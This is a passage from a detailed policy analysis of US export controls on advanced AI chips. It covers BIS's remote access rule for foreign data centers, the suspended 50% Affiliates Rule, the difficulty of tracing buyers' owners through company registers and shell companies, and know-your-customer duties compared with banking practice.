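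The 50% test is harder to find in the text. The disputed phrase contains no percentage and no instruction for a data center to add up its customers' shares. The National Law Review commentary mocks the idea that companies had been subject to such a prohibition since 2023 without seeing it, and describes the new reading as retroactive. BIS calls it a clarification. This was the second time in 2026 that BIS told companies what the law had been since November 2023. In May, it said the headquarters test had applied all along.

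What companies believed about the rules bears on whether they had fair warning, though it doesn't decide what the rules mean. If a congressional committee that wanted to restrict cloud access couldn't find a restriction in the rules, a data center operator in Jakarta could easily have missed it too.

The test can also give odd results because it depends on the size of the whole data center. Suppose the 32 racks in Jakarta stood alone and INF Tech rented them all. Its share would be 100%, and BIS would say that the export needed a license. Now suppose that the same data center had 40 more racks of the same kind, which it rented to Indonesian companies:

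32 ÷ (32 + 40) ≈ 44%

INF Tech would have the same chips under the same contract, but it would no longer be the primary user. Aivres would need a license only if INF Tech counted as an indirect purchaser. It isn't clear whether signing up before Indosat bought the racks would make it one.

The dispute matters less for new deals because the remote access rule adds a separate license requirement that starts at 12 million TPP, regardless of the customer's share. At the commentary's figure of about 2.6 million TPP per rack, the Jakarta racks total about 83 million TPP. The meaning of "for" still matters for exports between November 2023 and November 2026, and for small data centers that serve mainly Chinese customers but stay below the new threshold. A company that reports itself under BIS's reading admits to a violation that a court might not recognize, but if it stays silent, it risks a penalty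 if BIS is right.

### Has Congress given BIS power over computing services?

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which clearly lets it control chip exports, and it has long made some licenses depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. WilmerHale doubts that this authority covers everything in the remote access rule. In its view, BIS now appears to regulate a service that non-American companies provide with chips they already own, although BIS said in 2009 that the EAR didn't cover such services. National Law Review's legal analysis *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule "breaks new regulatory ground" by going beyond physical shipments.

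BIS regulates the rental of computing power by controlling the chips. It requires a license to ship chips to a data center that will serve restricted companies above the threshold, and it treats a later switch to that use as an in-country transfer.

This reasoning is strongest for chips that haven't shipped yet. It is weaker for chips that the same Chinese tenant has been using since 2025, because nobody is shipping them and their use hasn't changed. BIS nevertheless expects data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies to get a license by mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift.

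The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority by letting it restrict cloud access as it restricts exports. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. That is plausible, but an agency may also want explicit authority to avoid defending a contested reading in court. The House committee, which supports the bill, thought BIS could already act by restricting how buyers use exported chips and what American cloud providers may do. It expected the bill to make this simpler.

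The bill had some bipartisan support, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18, 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Legislation would matter most for data centers inside the United States. Chips in Virginia have never left the country, so there is no export or foreign transfer for BIS to license. The National Law Review commentary concludes that the remote access rule doesn't cover them either. Mahadik cites reports that Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips through the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Without a new law or separate restrictions on American providers, a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Johor could try to rent others in the United States.

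BIS's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about it. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the text.

### The case for renting

A Chinese company has less control over chips it rents than over chips it buys. Rented chips stay in someone else's building, in a country where officials can inspect them. If the customer turns out to work for the Chinese military, the owner can end its access the same day, which nobody can do with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. The House committee itself lists dependence on foreign cloud computing among China's weaknesses.

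But cutting off access affects only future work. A company that has spent three months training a model on rented chips can copy the weights to China and keep using them after the contract ends. The threat of a cutoff is also more credible if the owner can afford to lose the customer. According to the House committee, Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million before the ByteDance project, which would multiply that value roughly 25 times. A company that grows that much for one customer would find it very costly to turn that customer away.

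The other main defense is commercial. Nvidia gets paid when it sells the chips, whoever rents them later. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that the business brought "tens of billions of dollars and high-paying jobs home". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues more generally that selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology, and that bans push them to develop their own. Rental has some of the same effect, because customers who train on Nvidia chips keep writing software for them.

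The revenue the United States would lose without Chinese tenants depends on demand from other buyers. The House committee argues that licensed sales to China use up scarce memory and packaging capacity that could serve American buyers. If that is right, Nvidia could sell many of the chips now in Johor to other customers, and the loss would be much smaller than the value of the Chinese business.

Restricting rental may also increase smuggling. The National Law Review commentary notes that a data center owner has little reason to divert chips to China if it can serve Chinese customers from its existing location and apparently stay within the law. NDTV reported in 2024 that smuggling was too difficult to meet the needs of the largest Chinese AI companies, but the alleged diversion of servers worth $510 million in about three weeks of 2025 makes this seem less certain.

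## What would it take to trace who owns the buyer?

After BIS listed SenseTime and Inspur, they could keep buying American hardware through legally separate subsidiaries that it had not listed. To stop such a sale, the seller has to find out who owns its customer, and the law has to define how large a stake counts. US sanctions law sets the threshold at 50%. In September 2025 BIS copied that figure into the export rules, but six weeks later it suspended the change as part of a trade truce with China.

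### The 50 percent rule and its copy

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not do business. Its 50 percent rule extends these restrictions to any company that is at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if OFAC has never named it. Since OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014), the stakes of different sanctioned parties count together. In most sanctions programs, control alone does not trigger the rule. When a sanctioned party holds a large minority stake or controls a company by other means, OFAC only advises caution and warns that it may list the company later.

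BIS's version, the Affiliates Rule, extends an Entity List listing to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%. It does the same for BIS's list of military end users and for some of the parties that OFAC has sanctioned. It doesn't cover American companies, whoever owns them. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it chose 50% partly because sellers already had to check for that level of ownership to comply with OFAC's rules.

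The Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability, so a seller that ships to a covered company without a required license breaks the rule even if it did not know who owned the company, although its ignorance may reduce the penalty. A seller may normally rely on what its customer says unless there is a red flag, but under the Affiliates Rule it has a duty to establish who owns the customer.

The duty also reaches more companies than OFAC's does. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out in its comments on the rule that OFAC's restrictions generally bind Americans, while BIS's still apply to the goods when they are resold abroad. A Malaysian company that resells American servers to another Malaysian company would have to trace its customer's owners too.

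The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. On October 30 the United States and China agreed on a truce, and BIS suspended the rule from November 10. In exchange, China suspended the rare earth export controls it had announced in October and agreed to license exports of several other minerals, according to the National Law Review. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026), and BIS extended the suspension to match. Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns on January 10, 2027.

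The suspension is poor evidence about whether the rule works. The rule was in force for only six weeks, and BIS suspended it as a concession in a trade negotiation, not because of anything the agency had learned from enforcing it.

### Three ownership charts

Whether the Affiliates Rule covers a company can be surprising. In the first chart, a listed company owns half of B, and B owns half of C:

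Listed company → 50% → B → 50% → C

The listed company's economic stake in C, meaning its share of C's profits, is only a quarter:

50% × 50% = 25%

But the rule covers C. B is covered because a listed company owns half of it, and BIS then treats B like a listed company when it looks at who owns C. The same reasoning applies at each step down the chain. If each company owned half of the next, the fifth company below the listed one would still be covered, although the listed company's economic stake in it would be about 3%. OFAC's rule works the same way, as an example in Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* shows.

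If the listed company instead owns 49% of B, and B owns all of C, the listed company's economic stake in C is 49%, nearly twice as large as before, but the rule covers neither B nor C. A seller therefore has to start at the top of the chain and decide whether each company is covered before moving on to the next, rather than just multiply the percentages.

In the second chart, two listed companies each own a quarter of D:

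Listed company 1 → 25% → D ← 25% ← Listed company 2

25% + 25% = 50%

The rule covers D even if its two listed owners are rivals that have never cooperated. A seller that looked only for a majority shareholder would miss this. If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to D. In BIS's example, one owner holds 35% and the other 15%, and the stricter restrictions apply whichever owner is under them. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, notes that BIS's rule goes further than OFAC's, which generally adds up only stakes under the same type of sanctions.

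In the third chart, a listed company owns 49% of E and has a contract that lets it appoint most of E's directors:

Listed company → 49%, plus control of the board → E

The rule doesn't cover E. BIS confirmed in its FAQs that control without 50% ownership is not enough, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. Yet the listed company can decide what E buys and where E sends the goods. It might not be able to do that with C, because its stake there is indirect and somebody else owns the other half.

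### Ownership, control and headquarters

A control test would catch E. It treats a company as restricted if a restricted party can direct its decisions through shares, board seats or a contract. The headquarters test that BIS applies to advanced chips depends instead on where the ultimate parent is based, whether or not anyone is on a list.

The table compares the three tests for a buyer with its own headquarters in Singapore. It assumes that the ownership and control tests apply only to owners on the Entity List.

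| Who is behind the buyer | 50% ownership test | Control test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Chinese company owns all of it. | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A listed Chinese company owns half of B, which owns half of the buyer. | Covered | Depends on who runs B and the buyer | Unclear |
| Two listed Chinese companies own 25% each. | Covered | Covered only if they can direct it | Probably not covered |
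| A listed Chinese company owns 49% and appoints the board. | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| An unlisted Chinese citizen owns all of it personally. | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered on a plain reading |

The answers are unclear because BIS has not defined "ultimate parent company". A 49% owner that appoints the board is a parent if the term means whoever appoints the board, but not if it means whoever holds a majority of the shares.

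For advanced chips, the headquarters test already covers ordinary subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the Affiliates Rule would mainly add companies with several listed part-owners.

An ownership test is easier to apply than a control test because a seller can calculate a percentage from a list of shareholders. To find out who controls a company, the seller may have to read private contracts. But a precise threshold makes the test easier to avoid. A listed company that owns 50% of a subsidiary can sell 1% to a friendly buyer and still control the subsidiary. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A 25% threshold would cover more companies, but listed owners could hold 24% instead.

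In March 2026, OFAC published an advisory on sham transactions, in which a sanctioned person transfers property on paper but keeps an interest in it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC said it had met "numerous instances" of such transfers through opaque structures, including trusts. Lebedeva (2026), in *Sham Transactions & Sanctions Evasion*, argues that the advisory in effect moves the United States from an ownership test to a control test, as in the UK and the EU. That seems too strong, because OFAC describes the advisory as a supplement to the 50 percent rule, with factors for judging whether an owner really sold its stake.

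### What a trace requires

Suppose a server builder wants to know who owns a Singapore cloud company that has ordered $50 million worth of servers. It would have to:

1. Get the company's exact legal name and registration number, and look up its shareholders.
2. Look up the shareholders of each company on that list, in whatever country it is registered, and continue until it reaches people, governments or companies with widely traded shares.
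3. Compare every name with the US lists.
4. Work out the percentages from the top of the chain down.
5. Repeat the search shortly before shipment.

Each step can fail. The second fails if even one register is missing. If the builder can't see who owns the British Virgin Islands company that holds 60% of its customer, it has learned very little, however good the Singapore data are.

Translation makes the third step harder. A mainland Chinese company has its official name in Chinese characters and may trade under several English names, and two companies can have nearly the same English name. China gives each company an 18-character registration code, which would solve much of this problem if the seller had the code for both the shareholder and the listed company.

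The last step matters because owners change. A company can be 60% Chinese-owned when the seller checks in March and 40% when the seller ships in May. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had not said how often sellers must check again, or what they should accept as evidence that a listed owner has sold its shares. A listed company can also buy a customer after the chips arrive, and the seller would normally learn of this only if it sold to that customer again.

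Most large exporters pay data companies to trace a buyer's owners. The association warned that these companies use different data and may reach different answers about the same buyer. It also doubted that their tools could yet add up the stakes of several listed owners, as the second chart requires. It said that authorities in some countries may treat research into a company's military ties as espionage.

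### What company registers reveal

An ordinary company register names shareholders, but the person named may be a nominee who holds the shares for someone else. Many governments therefore also collect the names of beneficial owners. The places that matter most to the chip trade do this in different ways:

| Place | What companies must disclose | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Since March 2025, only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. | Mainly government agencies |
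| European Union | Companies report the people who own roughly a quarter or more, or who control them in another way. | Authorities, banks, and people with a legitimate interest |
| Singapore | Companies report anyone who holds more than 25% or has significant control. | Government agencies; the public can buy a list of registered shareholders |
| Hong Kong | Each company keeps its own register of those who hold more than 25% or have significant control. | Law enforcement officers; the public can see registered shareholders in company filings |

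The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have given the United States a much fuller register by requiring most small American companies to report their beneficial owners. But in March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network exempted every company formed in the United States. Front companies such as Hao Global in Texas and Janford Realtor in Florida therefore don't have to report, and most states don't ask for owners' names when somebody forms a company. Even without the exemption, a chip seller couldn't have searched the Treasury's register.

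A 2018 EU directive opened the registers of companies' real owners to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that general public access violated owners' privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaigners and those about to do business with a company who want to avoid a link to money laundering. A server builder worried about export controls would have to persuade those who run the register that its reason is similar enough to qualify.

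Even full access to these registers would not be enough to apply the 50 percent rule, because they are meant to identify people with large stakes, while the rule adds up stakes of any size. If two listed companies each held exactly 25% of a Singapore or Hong Kong company, neither would hold "more than 25%", so neither would have to appear on the register of controllers unless it also had significant control. They would appear in the list of ordinary shareholders only if they held the shares in their own names.

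### An experiment with shell companies

A register of owners is reliable only to the extent that someone checks the names entered in it. Often the only business that deals with the owner directly is a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for customers. Under international standards, these firms should establish who their customers are. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) tested whether they do.

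The three political scientists posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries and varied the messages at random. Some were written as if from customers who seemed low-risk, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them.

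In 48% of replies, providers asked for less identification than the standards require, including 22% in which they asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, but they asked for certified documents much less often when the customer offered to pay extra. Customers who looked like possible terrorist financiers got fewer replies and fewer offers of an anonymous company.

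The average rate understates how easily a determined buyer could succeed, because the buyer can keep asking. If each reply independently had a 22% chance of asking for no documents, the chance that at least one in ten would do so is:

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%

The percentages are shares of the replies, so they leave out providers that ignored the emails, and some providers that replied might have asked for documents later. The experiment is well over a decade old. Singapore and Hong Kong have introduced registers of controllers since then, and the numbers may be better today. But a restricted company can choose where to register its front, so a few countries with weak checks could be enough for it to hide its ownership.

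### When the percentage is unknown

Under Red Flag 29, which BIS wrote as part of the Affiliates Rule, a seller that learns a listed company has a stake in its customer must determine the percentage. If it can't, it must treat the customer like the listed owner and get a license wherever a sale to that owner would need one, unless a license exception applies. A 5% stake whose size the seller can't determine can therefore block a sale just as a 50% stake would.

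Law firms disagree about whether Red Flag 29 still applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters it does. Baker McKenzie reads the original suspension as covering every change the Affiliates Rule made.

The rule texts support Baker McKenzie's reading. Red Flag 29 is in part 732 of the EAR, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) expressly suspends the amendments to that part. BIS also wrote that it was suspending "all changes" made by the Affiliates Rule. In a note below the red flags in the online regulation, BIS wrote that paragraph 29 "was stayed" until November 9, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) names part 732 again and moves the date to January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring doesn't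 cite a provision that would keep the red flag in effect.

A drafting error may explain some of the confusion. The 2025 suspension lists numbered instructions that would take effect a year later. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) compared these numbers with the instructions in the Affiliates Rule and found that the list omitted the one creating Red Flag 29, as if BIS had left it in force. But the list goes up to 29, and the Affiliates Rule has only 17 instructions. The numbers probably come from an earlier draft of the suspension, in which BIS would have deleted each provision and restored it a year later.

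Until January 10, a seller doesn't need a license just because it can't establish the size of a listed company's stake in the buyer. But it still can't ignore the stake, and older red flags still apply. One is a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company, particularly if the seller used to supply the same product to that company.

### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, accepts that export controls are necessary but opposed the Affiliates Rule in its original form. It estimated that the rule would restrict thousands more companies, possibly tens of thousands, many of them in businesses unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

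The association worried most about ordinary products. A listing can cover goods that otherwise need no license for most buyers, and foreign companies make substitutes for many of them. The association expected foreign manufacturers to remove American parts from their products to avoid tracing their customers' owners. The United States would then lose sales without denying the listed companies anything.

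The association also argued that BIS was shifting its own work to industry. BIS had previously listed companies based on specific facts about them. Under the new rule, it would presume that every majority-owned affiliate was a risk, though it had given no examples of affiliates that diverted goods. The association wanted BIS to apply the rule only to listed companies with a record of diverting goods through affiliates, and to allow at least 60 more days before it took effect.

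BIS had answered some of this in advance. It argued that exporters should already be tracing owners for OFAC, and it let affiliates that pose no significant risk ask for an exemption. BIS expected only 245 additional license applications a year, but that figure leaves out sales abandoned before anyone applies. BIS (2025) acknowledged that it generally reviews applications for listed companies under a presumption of denial, so many sellers would probably drop the customer instead of applying.

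BIS has not yet responded to the comments it received. It said in both suspensions that it had not considered them but would in later rules.

The association's case is weaker for AI chips. Its point about substitutes applies better to common components than to Nvidia's most advanced chips, for which Chinese buyers have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price. Tracing also costs little compared with an order worth tens of millions of dollars, and sellers of advanced chips already have to find the ultimate parent for the headquarters test. The lack of examples is a fairer criticism. SenseTime's purchases show that a listed company can buy through unlisted subsidiaries, but a subsidiary's lawful purchase doesn't prove that the goods went to the parent.

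### What a clean owner can still do

Tracing works best against a restricted company that buys through a subsidiary it openly owns. Such a company would have to give up its shares in the subsidiary, hide them behind a nominee or stop buying. Using a nominee is risky because the nominee may keep the chips, demand more money or talk to the police.

Tracing ownership would have helped much less in the criminal cases, where the alleged lies were mostly about where the chips were going or who would use them. Hsu owned Hao Global, so Lenovo could have traced the company's ownership perfectly and still learned nothing about the buyer in Shenzhen.

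A share register also does not show who rents a company's computers. INF Tech could have signed the same contract with a data center whose owners were all American.

Investigators can still use hidden or suspicious ownership to decide where to look. C4ADS's finding that Megaspeed's beneficial owners may have ties to China is a good reason to count the company's chips, although it doesn't show that any are missing. A clean result is less informative. If a server builder traced the Madrid reseller to two Spanish sisters with no connection to China, it would know who owned the company, but not whether somebody had offered the sisters $13 million for the servers.

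## What would it take for sellers to know their customers' customers?

A seller that knows who owns its customer may still not know whom the customer serves. BIS has twice required companies to look beyond their direct customers. It did so in January 2025 for foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, and in November 2026 for companies that supply chips to foreign data centers.

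### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 foundries that use American technology have generally needed a license to make chips for it. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Nvidia's chips. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. TSMC had not supplied Huawei directly. It alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

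Foundries rely mainly on designers to tell them what a chip is for and how powerful it will be. BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as a red flag if the finished product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. But BIS explained in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a chip with fewer transistors can also exceed the performance limits. A designer could order a chip with just under 50 billion and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The foundry can't always check for this, because the designer's contract might forbid it to examine the design file, and even the file doesn't always reveal how the finished chip will perform.

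So BIS reversed the presumption. A foundry or packaging company must assume that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process falls under the strictest controls, and unless it can rebut that assumption, it needs a license to ship the chip anywhere in the world. Under the original rule, it could rebut the assumption if BIS had approved the designer, if the designer met BIS's criteria for an "authorized" designer, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company vouched for the finished chip. Foundries also send BIS quarterly reports on some of these designers, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

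This approach lets a foundry check the important facts itself. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can confirm the number of transistors with the packaging company. Sophgo's own description of its chip would no longer have been enough.

In November 2026 BIS made the rule depend more on who designed the chip. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, or in certain others including the five BIS had just added, nobody can rebut the presumption by vouching for the chip. Either BIS must have approved the designer, or the designer must qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify, so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

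### From chips to computing power

Section 744.24, which the remote access rule added to the EAR, applies a similar idea to rented computing power. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP scores. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply.

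National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low compared with the known rental deals. The 32 racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta are about seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are 108 times it. The threshold is also much lower than the level BIS set in May 2025, when it told sellers to be careful with data centers above 10 megawatts. The 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, not counting cooling.

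BIS set a fixed threshold in total processing performance (TPP), so a restricted company will be able to rent fewer and fewer chips below it as chips improve.

### One data center with five tenants

Suppose a data center near Madrid has 20 GB200 racks and wants to buy four more for its largest tenant, a Spanish bank. All the racks are at one site.

| Tenant | Racks | TPP (millions) | Does its computing power count? |
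|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish bank | 8 | 20.7 | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company | 3 | 7.8 | Yes, because its ultimate parent is in China |
| Hong Kong startup | 2 | 5.2 | Yes, because Hong Kong counts as part of China |
| French company that trains a model for a Beijing company | 4 | 10.4 | Yes, if the supplier knows about the work for Beijing |
| London reseller that won't name its customers | 3 | 7.8 | Unknown |

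The French company counts because BIS reads "for" to include a customer using computing power to train models for a restricted company, helping with the training, or providing the finished models. Even if the French company had only French shareholders and an office in Lyon, the seller would need to know about the company's client in Beijing.

None of the tenants known to count exceeds 12 million TPP alone. But the Singapore subsidiary and the Hong Kong startup do so together:

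7.776 million + 5.184 million = 12.96 million

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) identifies as an open question whether a data center has to add up the computing power that all its restricted tenants get. BIS refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which suggests a single total. Katten, however, describes the threshold as applying to each restricted company separately, and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. Until BIS settles the matter, a cautious operator would count all its restricted tenants' computing power together.

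If it does, the bank's four new racks apparently need a license too, because the requirement depends on which data center receives the chips, not on which tenant uses them. The Hong Kong startup's two racks could therefore delay the Spanish bank's expansion.

Now suppose the operator has a second site in Lisbon, where the Singapore subsidiary rents two more racks. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if a network, physical or digital, lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. With five racks across two linked sites, the subsidiary crosses the threshold by itself. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating restricted customers' computing power from the rest.

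The result changes if the subsidiary rents the Lisbon racks from an unrelated Portuguese company. The subsidiary still has five racks, but each operator would normally know only about its own contract, for three racks or for two. Neither contract puts its operator over the threshold.

### When the tenants change after the sale

Whether a supplier needs a license depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. If the Madrid data center has no restricted tenants in March, the seller can ship the racks without a license. If the operator signs a contract in June with a Shanghai company for six racks, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs the license. This applies even if the operator bought the racks secondhand and had no part in the original export.

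A supplier that ships without a license must tell the operator that switching later to a restricted use requires BIS's authorization, and must tell it to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. Katten says the notice must be in writing.

The notice removes one excuse but gives the seller no way to find out about the June contract. The seller might learn of it when the operator orders more racks, because the seller then has to ask about the tenants again. An operator that needs no more racks has no such reason to tell the seller anything. National Law Review advises suppliers to look for changes after delivery as well, though this would depend on what the data center agreed to report.

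### What the seller has to ask

Under BIS's general guidance, a seller that sees no red flag can usually rely on what its customer says. But under section 744.24, to show that it didn't know of a restricted use, a supplier has to obtain information about the data center's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are meant to establish who the data center's customers are, who owns them and what they want. The supplier must be able to give this information to BIS.

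The checks have to cover whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. BIS made the test this broad so that a company can't avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, and the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. In the Madrid example, the London reseller could hold up the whole order by not answering, because its three racks and any two of the racks that restricted tenants rent would together cross the threshold.

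BIS imposed the same reversal on foundries. It removes the main benefit of not asking, because a seller with no information on file is worse off than one that asked and got an innocent answer.

Section 744.24 also covers deals that the parties never hid. Aivres reportedly found INF Tech as a tenant before Indosat bought the racks in Jakarta, so Aivres could hardly have claimed not to know who would use them. The lawful rentals of 2024 to 2026 often involved large, openly Chinese tenants, so the section could affect a lot of computing power without anyone exposing a false statement.

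### Where the answers come from

Foundries can count transistors, but a data center can find out whether its tenant has a parent company in Shanghai only by looking the tenant up, asking it, or both. The reseller in London asks its customer, the data center asks the reseller, and the chip seller asks the data center. Each of them can pass on a false answer in good faith.

A dishonest tenant will therefore lie rather than stay silent. A reseller renting for a company in Beijing can name a design studio in Manchester as its customer and supply a plausible project description. The data center then has an answer on file, and the presumption no longer applies unless the answer itself raises a red flag. The supplier must obtain "sufficient information", but it's unclear how thoroughly it must check what it receives.

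The questions about ownership and control are also broader than the license requirement, which still depends on the undefined terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent". The questions cover any *person* located in a restricted country, and control as well as ownership. If a woman who lives in Shanghai owned all of a Singapore company that rents ten racks, the data center would have to report her, even though the license requirement probably wouldn't cover her company.

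The supplier then has to decide what her ownership means. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be adopting a broader reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control. If so, the requirement might cover a company whose minority owner appoints its board, and possibly her company too. On a narrower reading, her ownership is only a reason to ask where her company really has its headquarters and whom it serves.

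Even the broader questions miss some people. If Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, moved to Singapore, she would no longer be a person located in China, whatever her ties to companies there. People can also misstate who is in control. Singapore's police found that Huang had knowingly played down her role in Megaspeed. If Megaspeed had been a data center's tenant, a truthful answer about her on a questionnaire might have alerted the supplier to her, but the supplier would have had to rely on Megaspeed to give one.

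### Stricter checks and independent audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose two ways to improve on such questionnaires. Their proposal predates the remote access rule and was meant for chip buyers, but data centers could apply much of it to their tenants.

The first is an enhanced KYC check for sales that BIS defines as high-risk, such as orders that don't fit the buyer's business. At present, Avellar and Grunewald write, exporters mostly collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. An enhanced check would have three steps:

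1. The exporter collects the buyer's registration number, its parents, shareholders and beneficial owners with their percentages, the names of its directors and top executives, the intended use, and the addresses where the chips will run.
2. It compares these names with five US government lists and searches for hidden links, probably with a commercial service that draws on company filings.
3. It signs a standard form stating that it verified the owners and resolved any red flags, and uploads the form and the evidence to a BIS website.

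Unlike a longer questionnaire, the second step gives the exporter information that the buyer didn't provide. But a service with old or incomplete records could miss a well-hidden owner and report no problems. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually have to accredit these services.

Their other proposal is an audit of whether exporters do the checks properly. BIS would set a threshold, such as a certain number of chips sold to one customer within 12 months. For each customer above it, the exporter would submit a report from an accredited auditor or data service in a standard, machine-readable format. Software at BIS would compare the reports with export licenses and shipping records and flag any large customer without a report. BIS staff would review the high-risk cases.

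BIS needs shipping records to compare with exporters' reports because an exporter with something to hide could leave out a customer. Those records wouldn't reveal tenants, since nothing is shipped when a company rents a rack in Madrid. To discover an unreported tenant, an auditor would need the data center's bills or usage records.

An audit can confirm that the exporter asked every required question without checking whether the answers were true. An auditor could go further by picking ten tenants at random and contacting their clients independently. The auditor would also have to be independent, unlike the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Super Micro case.

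Avellar and Grunewald rate both measures "Medium", one grade above checks of export documents. They think the measures give meaningful assurance, but that a sophisticated actor can evade them. They describe enhanced KYC as a way to screen buyers before a sale, not to monitor them afterwards. The BIS website and the accreditation system don't exist yet.

### What banks have learned about hidden customers

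Banks have more experience with this problem than chip sellers do. Since 2018, an American bank that opens an account for a company has generally had to identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it, plus one person who manages it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes a proposal of November 17, 2026 to ease these duties. A bank could get the owners' names from a third party instead of from the company, but the company would have to certify that they were accurate, so the bank would still depend on the company's word.

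A recent case suggests how someone can pass such checks and stay hidden. On October 1, 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned the A7 Network, a Russia-linked payment system that it says was used by sanctioned parties, including Iranian ones. Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) explains the method. A customer gave A7 the details of a purchase, and A7 assigned another company, a "sub-agent", to appear in the documents as the buyer or payer. The payment could go through a bank account outside Russia. The bank saw one company paying another, often for real goods, and the documents it received did not name the customer who benefited.

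The London reseller could do the same for a company in Beijing. The data center could check the reseller's registration, owners and directors, get correct answers, and still not learn about the Beijing company, which is the customer that matters.

Banks do have one advantage over chip sellers, because they can see where a customer's money comes from. Hsu's bank, for instance, could see the transfers from China that Lenovo couldn't. Even if a bank fails to stop a customer, the records it keeps to meet its KYC duties can help investigators reconstruct what happened, although chips that have already left are hard to get back.

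American regulators seem to think some of the paperwork is wasted. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed focusing its supervision on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, as other agencies had done in April. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes this as part of a move to reduce the burden on banks and direct their effort toward higher-risk customers.

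Simple arithmetic explains why such checks produce so many files. Imagine 1,000 tenants, of which 10 are fronts. Suppose that a check flags half of the fronts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest tenants. It then flags 5 fronts and about 50 honest companies:

5 ÷ (5 + 50) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but whenever fronts are rare, even a fairly good check will flag mostly honest companies. Staff who clear ten honest customers for every front they find may start to treat the work as a formality.

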